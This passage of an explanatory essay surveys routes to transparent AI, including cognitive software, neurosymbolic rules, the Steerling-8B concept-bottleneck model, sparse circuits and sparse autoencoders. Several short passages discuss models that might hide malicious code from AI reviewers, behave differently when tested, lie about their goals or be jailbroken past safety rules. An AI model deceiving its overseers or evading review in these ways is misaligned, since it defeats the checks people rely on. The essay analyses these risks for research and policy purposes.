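Conjecture's plan is closer to Maria's case, because the language model stays in the running system. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the company worked on mechanistic interpretability before it turned to this approach, so it moved from studying opaque networks to trying to depend on them less. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* advised builders to "Build AI by component, using LLMs [large language models] sparingly". The long-term aim was a system that reasons in ways people can follow. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* says such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

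The company wanted to build what it called cognitive software, meaning programs for tasks that a manager could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but that nobody can yet express in ordinary code. In late 2024 it set out a five-phase plan. The first phase was Tactics, a platform on which developers could write and run such programs without managing servers. The second was CTAC, a new programming language that mixes ordinary commands with requests to a language model. In the third, engineers would join many small programs into larger systems while keeping track of what the whole system does.

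The last two phases were much more ambitious. In the fourth, Conjecture hoped to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, checking what it had learned and how it generalised after each piece. Ideally this would start from an "empty" language model that had learned patterns of language but no facts. Conjecture said it couldn't afford to build one and described this research as highly speculative. The fifth phase was to emulate human reasoning. Leahy said he was most confident about the first three phases.

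Developers could already try Conjecture's platform and an early version of the language, but control over what a model knows was still research. Leahy saw the approach as a way to stay below the most powerful level of AI, not as a way to build AI at that level safely. He considered building less understandable systems a political choice that governments would have to prevent.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture chapter was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, as its US director (Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* dates both to the same retrospective). Conjecture says it is looking for new partners for Tactics on an undated page that also promises users can "Review every step of the process". A company can close for many reasons, and plenty of developers connect language models to ordinary code without Conjecture's tools. But Conjecture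 is no longer working on the later phases, which would have made the language model itself easier to check.

### Joining networks to logic

Neurosymbolic AI is an older research field that combines neural networks with formal logic. In Maria's case, a network reads and a separate set of rules determines the decision, but many neurosymbolic researchers want a closer connection. *AI beyond ChatGPT* (Garcez, 2025) describes a cycle in which researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about what it has learned, and return the consolidated knowledge to it before training it further.

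One way to put a rule into a network is to penalise the network for breaking it. Suppose the rule is that anyone who receives a state pension is an adult. For each person, the network gives a score a between 0 and 1 for "receives a pension" and a score b for "is an adult". Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × max(0, a − b).

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the violation is 0.3, and training pushes the scores to reduce it. If b is at least as high as a, there is no penalty. The number λ sets how much the rule matters compared with accurate predictions. An auditor can read the rule but can't assume that the network obeys it, because the penalty discourages violations on the training examples and the network may still break the rule on a new case. A rules engine that checks the output would catch the violation, at least when the rule is about things that appear in the output.

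Garcez reports that researchers extracted rules from a network that predicted problem gambling, then looked for indirect gender bias, where a model treats men and women differently through other variables. They also measured the rules' fidelity, meaning how well they match the network. Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations of a black box applies to these rules too. Garcez's third stage partly answers this objection, because it feeds the extracted rules back into the network to change it, rather than only using them to describe it.

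But Garcez writes that achieving safety, fairness, data efficiency and trust "will require breakthroughs in neurosymbolic AI", and he expects the next decade of research to make important progress. He lists extracting useful descriptions from very large networks among the core challenges. He also thinks that neural networks have to be the foundation of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Segerie and Gédéon's hope of replacing them with plain code. A company that sells a "neurosymbolic" product as transparent may be selling something like Maria's rules engine, which exists, or the kind of integration that Garcez is still working towards.

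Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. For decades, his staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer in formal logic, including facts so obvious that people rarely write them down, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Cyc can answer a question by combining these statements, and it can show each step of its reasoning. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for combining Cyc with language models. The language model would write fluently and suggest new knowledge, while Cyc would check claims and provide reasoning that people can inspect.

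This would help most with errors that contradict something Cyc already contains. It would help less in Maria's case, because somebody or something has to translate "stays most weekends" into logic before Cyc can reason about it. If the translation is wrong, Cyc can reason correctly from it and still reach a wrong answer.

### When readable rules pile up

Even without a language model, a large collection of rules can be hard to understand. Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements. Reading ten million of them at one a minute, eight hours a day for 230 days a year, would take about ninety years. Each statement has a definite meaning, so Cyc is transparent in Lipton's sense that its parts have meanings, but nobody can work through all of it.

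XCON shows how this affects the people who maintain such a system. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the late 1970s for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, to check customers' orders and fill in missing parts. Each rule consisted of conditions and an action the system could take whenever they were met. XCON was a commercial success, but it grew from hundreds of rules to thousands, and the staff had to revise many of them every year because of new products. Changing the system became so difficult that the company created a more structured rule language and began rewriting XCON in it.

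The trouble is that rules interact: one rule can create the conditions for another or prevent it from applying, and the order in which rules take effect may not be written down. A system with 5,000 rules has about 12.5 million pairs that might affect each other, not counting groups of three or more. Adding an explicit order and dividing the rules into separate modules removes most of these possible interactions, which is why programmers organise code that way.

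Language models can make the same mess much faster. In the Voyager experiment, GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by building a library of short programs, called skills, and reusing old skills in new ones. It acted in the game only through this code, which people could read. Conjecture found this encouraging, as did Segerie and Gédéon. But Conjecture noticed that, alongside sensible skills for crafting a chest or mining coal, the library also acquired ones with names such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would have written one general mining skill that took the number of pieces of coal as an input.

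Maria can still understand the decision on her claim if the log lists the four rules that applied to her. She doesn't need to know about the thousands that didn't. A large rule base is much less transparent to a regulator who wants to know whether any claimant could be treated unlawfully, because she has to consider combinations of rules that may never have come up. Segerie and Gédéon propose continually rewriting the code to keep it short and well organised. Stockfish suggests that this is possible, at least for a program with one clear goal.

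### Tasks that resist plain code

For some tasks, nobody has managed to write good rules. Leahy asks why neural networks easily recognise dogs when doing it with ordinary code is "hell". Telling in advance which tasks suit which method is, in his view, a vast unsolved problem in computer science, and he doesn't expect a solution soon. He suggests using as much code as possible and tightly limiting the neural parts.

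Segerie and Gédéon tried this on flowers. They chose a category from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, that consists mostly of daisies. They described the flower as a flower head, leaf and stem, with the head made up of petals and a central disk. They used an existing segmentation model to cut each photograph into pieces, and trained small networks of 960 parameters to recognise individual parts. Networks of 25 parameters then combined the results.

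The petal, disk, leaf and stem networks were each right about 90% of the time, and the flower-head network 85%. Half of the test photographs showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. The complete system scored 76%. A single small network trained in the ordinary way scored 92%, so the system built from named parts made three times as many mistakes.

Segerie and Gédéon replaced the early prototype's petal network with another that they had trained separately on slightly different data, and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy. Engineers could therefore test or improve one part without retraining the rest, which is usually not possible with an ordinary network.

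But much of the difficult work took place outside the readable structure. The segmentation model, itself a large neural network, divided the picture into pieces. The researchers wanted a language model to sort the training pieces into petals, leaves and so on, but found this too unreliable and did it by hand. The readable label "petal" still stands for a trained network of 960 numbers. As with Maria's email, people can easily follow the process only after something opaque has turned the raw material into named facts.

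Segerie and Gédéon say the central uncertainty is whether plain code, or code with a few small networks, could ever beat AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, or GPT-2, an early language model from 2019. They give some reasons for hope. Human programmers are slow, so their failure to write a good Go program by hand may only show they ran out of time. Researchers have also extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, which suggests that at least some of what a network learns can be stated separately. But their flower prototype doesn't test the idea on language, where the need is greatest, and even beating GPT-2 would be a very low bar.

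### Who reads the code

If these obstacles are a matter of effort, AI models may be able to do the work. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would acquire about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code each, those concepts would take 100 million lines, which they say is about the size of Apple's macOS. They also quote a forecast that by 2030 the owner of a leading model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. By their estimate, Google's entire codebase took 30,000 engineers 20 years, or about 600,000 years of work. If the forecast is even roughly right, there would be enough labor to write the code.

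Reading the code would be a problem. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, she would need 333 years to read 100 million lines. A company with 333 reviewers could finish in a year, but by then the models would have changed the code. Tests don't remove the problem. Segerie and Gédéon admire SQLite, a widely used database program that has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, their very broad system would have 59 billion lines of tests, which would take one reviewer almost 200,000 years to read.

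Under the proposal, language models would review the changes and write tests, other models would try to break the code, and people would concentrate on the problems these checks find instead of reading everything. The proposal acknowledges that this needs scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise work that is too large or too difficult for them to check directly. Researchers are still developing such methods. The proposal avoids having to understand a giant network, but it relies on other giant networks to check that its code is safe, and research is needed to establish when their results can be trusted.

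Deliberate flaws are harder to find than honest mistakes. The Underhanded C Contest challenged programmers to write code that looked innocent but did something malicious, and the winning entries show how well people can hide such behavior in a few dozen readable lines. A capable model might learn to do the same. As a working assumption, Segerie and Gédéon neglect this kind of deep deception because they think people probably overestimate it. Anyone who doubts that assumption has less reason to trust the review.

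Plain code still gives reviewers advantages they don't have with a network's weights. They can run one function separately, compare two versions line by line, or give the same file to several people and several unrelated tools. Organisations can also forbid styles of code that are hard to check. For C programs, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires every loop that is meant to end to have a fixed maximum number of repetitions, which a checking tool can confirm. Rules like this leave fewer places to hide a fault, and engineers can also use formal proof for small critical parts.

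Human review therefore limits this approach more for large programs than for small ones. The rules for Maria's benefit fit on a page, and two officials could check a proposed change in a morning. The office should probably use any remaining staff time to reread a sample of claimants' emails, because mistakes in how the model interprets them are much harder to notice than mistakes in the rules.

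## Available now by training language models to be interpretable

Maria's benefit office could limit what its language model did, but the model itself stayed a black box. The third version of the claim is that developers can train a model differently from the start, so that every word it produces comes with a breakdown into ideas people can name. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released such a model, with eight billion weights that anyone can download. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates (a word or part of one) to the prompt, to concepts a human can understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), published that August, gives a full account of the design and the evidence for it.

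The design extends the concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a model's output pass through variables tied to ideas people can name. A bird classifier of this kind might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then name the species from those estimates alone. Experts can list the features of birds, but Guide Labs found no list of ideas broad enough for a general language model, so it made one.

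### A library of 33,732 concepts

The company started with 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long. A language model, Mistral Small, gave every chunk a set of short tags. A passage about a video game might get "gaming", "how-to" and "informative". A program then sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and removed the incoherent clusters. Mistral Small named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Adding short lists of concepts for tone, demographic references and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) brought the total to 33,732. A smaller model then applied these labels to the roughly 11 billion chunks of text used to train Steerling-8B.

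These labels are rough. They show that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk but not where, and they may miss concepts that are present. Guide Labs had Mistral Small rate how well the smaller model's labels fitted new text, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". In checks on the earlier stages, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small's, so the true fit may be somewhat better.

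### How a score becomes a sum

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. For each token in the vocabulary, the output layer has a list of weights of the same length. It scores a token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's weights, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

Steerling's concept module sits between the hidden state and the output layer. From the hidden state, it estimates how strongly each concept is present, as an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a direction, which is its own list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. Whatever part of the hidden state this fails to reproduce is the residual. The score of a token y is then

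score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y,

where k and K are the activations and directions of the known concepts (those in the library), u and U are those of a second set called unknown concepts, ε is the residual, and W_y is the output layer's weights for y. The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

This example uses invented numbers and lists of two entries instead of Steerling's 4,096. Suppose the text is "If the tenant pays late, the landlord may charge a", and the hidden state is (3, 2). The output weights are (2, 1) for "penalty" and (2.2, 0.5) for "deposit".

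| Part | Activation | Direction | Product | Adds to "penalty" | Adds to "deposit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law (known) | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| Football (known) | 0.1 | (1, 3) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Unknown concept 417 | 0.5 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Residual | | | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| Total | | | (3, 2) | 8.00 | 7.60 |

An auditor can check this sum exactly. If she sets "contract law" to zero and changes nothing else in the table, the score of "penalty" has to fall by 3.6, so the explanation is faithful in that narrow sense.

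But the largest contribution to a word may not be the reason the model chose it over another. "Contract law" adds even more to "deposit" than to "penalty", so it pushes the model towards "deposit". "Penalty" still wins by 0.4, and unknown concept 417 supplies all of that lead because the differences from the other three parts cancel out. Madsen and colleagues rank concepts by how much they add to the token the model produced. Explaining why the model chose one word over another also requires comparing how much each concept adds to the two words.

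An exact sum is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the concepts, so the sum would balance even if the concept directions were random. The sum is informative only if the residual is small and the names fit the concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which came eight months before the full account, described a design with no residual, so everything had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the residual out of a smaller model but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

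### What an auditor can do with an unknown concept

Steerling has 101,196 unknown concepts, three for each known one, for a total of about 135,000. Late in training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest activations. An auditor therefore has to read at most 160 entries per token, plus the residual. A 200-token answer could still produce 32,000 entries, so the company adds up each concept's contributions over a chunk of text and shows the largest totals.

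Guide Labs calls a concept "unknown" or "discovered" if nobody named it before training. These concepts learn to reproduce the parts of the hidden state that the known concepts don't capture. An auditor can see how much an unknown concept, such as number 417, contributed and which words it makes more likely, and she can switch it off. She can also name it, but the name is a post-hoc explanation and needs testing like any other.

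Madsen and colleagues say that explanations fitted after training may differ from one training run to the next because of the Rashomon effect, and that fixing the concept library in advance solves this problem. Every run then has to use the same list of concepts. This helps with the 33,732 known concepts, but each run produces its own unknown ones, so unknown concept 417 could mean something different in the next run.

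### Five conditions, and what they leave out

Madsen and colleagues call a model "inherently interpretable", for a particular kind of explanation, if its training procedure ensures five things:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how a score will change when someone changes one of those variables. The difference between the predicted and actual change stays within a stated tolerance.
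3. Validity: training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.
4. Interpretation: the name and description of each variable accurately tell people what it encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the remainder.

The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the other two concern what people can learn from it. The table above shows how the design provides nativeness and agreement. Validity matters most for explanations that trace an answer to the prompt. To find out how much a word mattered, a researcher has to compare the score with and without the word. But an ordinary language model has never learned what a gap in the text means, so the score may change only because the input is strange.

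Guide Labs therefore trained Steerling to fill in hidden tokens. A mask token replaces each one, and masks appear so often in training that the model learns to treat them as missing information. To write text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, in any order. To score how much each word of a prompt affects the output, the company's method gradually moves the word from the mask to its real value and adds up the effect.

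The definition is deliberately limited. Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable", and they write that the guarantee covers only particular questions about an output. In Lipton's terms, nobody could work through Steerling by hand, and only its parts near the output layer have meanings.

The link to training data is weaker than the other two. Guide Labs says in its announcement that users can trace tokens to the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues claim only that the system retrieves the training passages most similar to the output, and they say this isn't evidence of influence. The similarity is also measured indirectly, because a separate model produced the index of training passages and a small network has to translate Steerling's internal numbers into that model's before the search. Schumer wanted people to learn where an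 answer came from, but this search can only show them text that resembles the answer, which an ordinary language model with a search index could also do.

### Do the names fit?

Guide Labs tested the fourth condition in a study with people. For each concept, researchers listed the words that occur unusually often in text labelled with that concept, ranked by lift. A word's lift is its frequency in the labelled text divided by its frequency in all text. If "ballot" makes up 0.2% of the words under an election concept and 0.01% of words overall, its lift is 20.

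In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the word lists for 100 concepts, named each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable idea. They judged the idea recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In the second phase, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the lists without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, names from the library averaged 3.98 and names written by people in the first phase averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from nearby but different concepts averaged 2.72 or lower, so the annotators did not rate every name highly.

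The library's names are therefore about as good as people's, though people often find the evidence unclear. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't validate every concept. The study also tests the library, not the trained model. The word lists came from the labelled text, so the annotators would have given the same answers even if Steerling had learned nothing from the labels.

To test the model itself, the researchers took the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and had Mistral Small rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating after the last stage of training was 3.81 out of 5, where 4 means the tokens mostly represent the concept, with some noise. But Mistral Small had also tagged the original text and named the clusters. The result would be more convincing if the ratings came from an independent judge or the annotators from the first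 study.

### How much passes through the concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling in three stages: a long pretraining run, a shorter mid-training run that corrected some weaknesses, and a final stage that taught it to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues report these measurements after each one:

| Measurement | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score from concepts, known and unknown | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
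| Match between names and favoured tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The first row includes the unknown concepts, so its nearly full coverage doesn't show how much the known concepts account for. In the invented example, the same formula gives 76% for "penalty", although the two named concepts account for only 51%. An auditor would want to see the known concepts' share separately.

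Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model, which had only a small effect on several standard tests. This is better evidence than the percentages because it tests the model without the unexplained part. But the smaller model lost too much capability when its designers left the residual out from the start. Other work may depend on the residual more than the standard tests do.

Independence loss measures how far the known and unknown parts vary together. If both carry the same information, switching off a named concept may leave its content in an unnamed one. Mid-training reduced the loss, but instruction training raised it by 85%, to well above where it started. The paper's text calls this change a decrease but explains it as more overlap between known and unknown concepts. More overlap fits the table, so "decrease" is probably a slip. Madsen and colleagues tentatively attribute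 the change to neighbouring passages differing more in conversations than in ordinary documents, which makes concepts harder to predict. The instruction-trained version, which most people would use, has the worst separation of the three.

They also used results from small models to predict the loss at Steerling's size. A formula based only on total computation gave 2.157, so Steerling's loss of 1.546 after mid-training looked better than expected. A second formula, which treats model size and amount of text separately and fits the small models more closely, gave 0.624, and by that estimate Steerling did much worse than predicted. The claim that larger models keep these channels more separate is therefore less well supported than the claim that they get better at detecting concepts.

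### Steering against simply asking

If the concepts control the output, people should be able to steer the model with them. Guide Labs steers the model towards a concept by adding that concept's direction to the hidden state at several layers as the model generates text. They tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for how much of the concept it contained and from 0 to 2 for quality. They combined the two average scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

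| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but it made the writing worse. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was slightly below the earlier model's score with prompting, and the mid-trained model may respond better to prompts too. Prompting is still the better method for a user who wants text about elections. Steering might be more useful for keeping a topic out, since a user can't turn it off with a prompt, but these scores only measure how well it puts a topic in.

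After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts, less common ones, never activated, however strongly the researchers injected their directions. They concluded that the model couldn't respond to this kind of interference because its training had never included it, so it failed their third condition. During mid-training they therefore rewarded the model for activating a concept when they injected its direction, and for giving more probability to that concept's high-lift words. The better scores show that a developer can teach a model to respond to these controls, but they are weaker evidence about how it uses the same concepts when nobody is steering it.

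### The network behind the concepts

The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's weights. An opaque network does most of the text processing, and its hidden state determines which concepts activate and how strongly. If Steerling had read Maria's email and answered that she lives with a partner, it might have listed "cohabitation" as the main concept behind the answer. Maria would still not know why the network had activated that concept for a husband who stays most weekends.

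Ismail and colleagues have a partial reply. The method that traces scores to the prompt can also trace an activation to it, so a user can follow a chain from the words to the concept to the answer. For Maria, the chain might start at "stays most weekends", which would help her find the sentence to dispute. She wouldn't learn from it how the network interpreted that sentence, or what it would have output for a husband who stayed only on Saturdays. She could answer the second question by changing the email and running the model again.

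Another difficulty is that most of the concepts are topics, a limitation that Madsen and colleagues acknowledge and hope later libraries will improve on. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 and correctly answers 408, "arithmetic" may well be the leading concept, but it could also be the leading concept if the model wrongly answered 418. A list of topics shows only what an answer is about. To judge whether the reasoning was sound, an auditor would need to see the steps, which take place in the part of the network that nobody can read.

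Topics are enough for some purposes. A lender could check whether a concept for ethnicity contributed to a refusal letter, and a publisher could check whether concepts from fiction contributed to a medical answer. These checks work only if each concept represents what its name suggests and nothing else.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

Researchers call it concept leakage when a concept carries information that its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score can be accurate, and switching it off has exactly the predicted effect, but the name is misleading because it leaves out gender.

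Leakage is possible because an activation is a number, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose "sports" has an activation of 0.80 in passages about men and 0.83 in passages about women. A difference of 0.03 would hardly affect the output, but small differences across 32 concepts could add up, even though a lender who checked the list of concepts would not find gender on it.

Training can encourage a concept to carry information that its name doesn't describe. One part of the objective rewards the model for predicting text, so it rewards any useful information that reaches the output layer through a concept, whatever the concept's name. Another part rewards activations that match the labels. Each label covers a whole chunk, so the training program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens, then compares that probability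 with the label. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. Many different patterns of activation give the same probability, so the pattern can also encode other information.

Guide Labs' main protection against hidden information in the concepts was to replace the model's own activations with the correct labels part of the time, since a label can't contain anything extra. The replacement rate started at 100% and fell to 50% by the end of pretraining. It reached zero during mid-training, because users' text comes without labels and the model has to work without them. After that, the text-prediction objective could again push hidden information into the concepts, and the label objective was the main restraint.

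A strict bottleneck also has this problem, and it loses accuracy because its list of concepts never covers everything a task needs. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe hybrid designs that add a side channel for the missing information. They still classify these designs as interpretable by design, but say that the designs "trade partial structural fidelity for enhanced capability". In one of them, CB-LLM, training removes concept-related information from the side channel. Steerling makes a similar trade with its unknown concepts and residual, and uses the independence loss to keep the channels separate.

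An outsider could test for leakage fairly easily by collecting passages with the same labels, half about men and half about women, and trying to predict the gender from the 32 activations alone. If the predictions were right much more often than chance, the activations would contain information that their names don't describe.

### Training on the measure of success

A short forum post on the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more general objection that training on concept labels could make the model appear interpretable while the concepts it displays have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model might satisfy a measure of interpretability without becoming interpretable, just as a student who knows the exam questions in advance can pass without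 learning the subject.

The design answers the objection as stated in the post, which is tentative and asks for specialists' views. Concept contributions are terms in the score, so changing them changes the score. But a concept can affect the output and still be mislabeled, and the same training pressure could cause this.

Madsen and colleagues track interpretability with four measurements, and found that all four improve as models get larger. They concluded that, by these measures, larger models are easier to understand. Three of the four measure things that training directly rewards: detecting the labelled concepts, keeping the known and unknown parts separate, and leaving little in the residual. Larger models generally get better at whatever they are trained to do, so improvement on these three is less surprising than it sounds.

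The fourth measurement, the match between names and favoured tokens, was a fairer test during pretraining because nothing rewarded it directly. Steerling scored 3.73 then, which is good evidence that the labels shaped what the model learned. Mid-training rewarded the model for favouring each injected concept's high-lift words, which is close to what this test measures, so the small later gains add little evidence.

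Guide Labs made these measurements itself, and its product Clarity runs on Steerling. Because the weights are public, others can check the results with different judges and with tests that weren't used in training.

### Making the connections sparse

Developers can also build interpretability into training without concept labels. Gao and colleagues describe one such method, Codebook Features, which forces a network to express its hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a learned list. People can often interpret the entries, but the method's developers tested it mainly on small models. Other designs simplify the connections between a network's parts without specifying what each part means.

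In an ordinary network with 1,000 units in each layer, there are a billion possible paths from one output back through three layers. If every unit had only five incoming connections, there would be 125 paths. Limiting connections this way means forcing nearly all the weights w₁ to wₙ in each unit's formula to be exactly zero. A unit with few connections is also less likely to mix unrelated jobs, because it gets information from fewer places.

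In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published experiments with language models of this kind, called weight-sparse transformers (a transformer is the standard network design for language models). After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, so the model had to learn with very few connections. Then, for each of a set of simple tasks in Python code, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. This left a circuit, a small group of units and connections that could do the task on its own.

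One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks but requires the two ends to match. In the circuit, one unit detects that a quotation mark is present and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text and raises the score of the matching mark. People can follow every step of this process, and when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections, the model could no longer do the task.

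Steerling doesn't give this kind of account. For the same piece of code, it might list "Python programming" among its concepts without showing how it kept track of which mark came first. But Steerling's concepts are named in advance and cover thousands of subjects, while a researcher studying a sparse model has to choose a task, find its circuit and work out what each unit does. The OpenAI models were also far smaller and less capable than frontier models. Their circuits for harder tasks, such as tracking what a variable contains, were more complicated and only partly explained.

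## The case that breakthroughs are needed

The argument that transparency needs breakthroughs is about frontier models, which developers train in the ordinary way. It has five steps:

1. The most capable AI systems are trained neural networks.
2. Training doesn't give the parts of a network meanings that people can read.
3. Present methods recover only some of what these networks compute.
4. Nobody can be confident that a system is safe without knowing what it computes.
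5. Assurance about the most capable systems therefore has to wait for new science.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, though supporters often leave it unstated. Doctors gave people aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because its effects on patients were good enough evidence. If external tests could provide good enough evidence about AI, the first three steps could all be true and nobody would have to wait for breakthroughs.

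People who think transparent AI is available now object to different steps of this argument. Rudin can accept all of it for chatbots, since she only denies that bail and loan decisions need such systems. Segerie and Gédéon hope to make the first step false by replacing networks with plain code. Guide Labs denies the second, because it trained Steerling so that some of the model's parts are tied to named concepts. Hardly anyone denies the third, now that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz has conceded that the firm was wrong to call the black-box problem resolved. Engineers who use a language model only to read letters deny the fourth, since they think outsiders can check a system that has one opaque part.

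### Why supporters think testing is not enough

The best-known statement of the argument is Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei contrasts language models with software whose parts programmers added for a purpose. The developers of a language model choose its general design, data and training method, much as a gardener chooses a plant and a trellis, and its mechanisms grow during training.

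Amodei defends the fourth step with an argument about deception. Developers can look for dishonesty by talking to a model, but he compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. A model might also behave differently because it is being tested, which aspirin can't do in a drug trial. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and developers can find one only by trying it. He thinks that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically.

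Anthropic sells the kind of model that Amodei describes, and he writes that the company will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage with customers who need explanations. But people with other interests agree with him about the third step. In July 2025, the White House called for breakthroughs in interpretability in *America's AI Action Plan*. It wrote that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The academic paper *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as generally black boxes and says that work on interpreting them is still at an early stage.

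To reverse-engineer a network, researchers have to divide it into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) lists unsolved problems at each of these stages. Much of the recent work has gone into finding the right parts.

### More ideas than units

The obvious way to divide a network is into its individual units. Early research on image models made this look promising. Amodei recalls that researchers found a unit that detected cars and worked out that it relied on signals from wheel detectors underneath. When his colleagues tried this on language models in 2021, they found a few units they could interpret, but the vast majority responded to unrelated words and ideas.

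The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features (ideas or properties it tracks) than it has units, because each feature can be a direction across many units instead of a unit of its own. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to track whether a text is about law, is in French, or mentions football. It could represent law as (1, 0), French as (−0.5, 0.87) and football as (−0.5, −0.87), which are spaced evenly around a circle. If a text has several of these features, the layer adds their directions. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching entry in that feature's direction, adds the results and turns negative totals into zero.

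| Features in the text | The two units | Reading for law | Reading for French | Reading for football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can therefore represent three features, as long as all three rarely occur together. But a researcher who watches only the first unit will see it change with law, French and football, and won't be able to give it a sensible name.

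Larger layers have room for many more features. Cosine similarity measures the overlap between two directions, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in a layer with n units, it is typically about 1/√n. Google's small model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers in its hidden state, so random directions overlap by about 0.02. The model can fit far more than 2,304 features with little interference, provided that few are active at once.

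This is the main support for the second step of the argument. A network that tracks more features can predict text better, and ordinary training rewards good predictions but doesn't reward parts that people can read. Steerling's training does reward readable parts, so the second step is true of how companies usually train models but may not be true of every training method.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

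If the features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the numbers inside the first while leaving the first unchanged. For a list of numbers x taken from one layer, the autoencoder calculates a strength z for each of m features and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = max(0, Ex + b),

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

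The table of weights E, called the encoder, decides when each feature is active. The directions d₁ to dₘ make up the decoder, and b and c are constants. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, so each x is a sum of a few features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the autoencoder as projecting the layer into a much larger space to unpack the superposition. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it, or ask a language model to do so.

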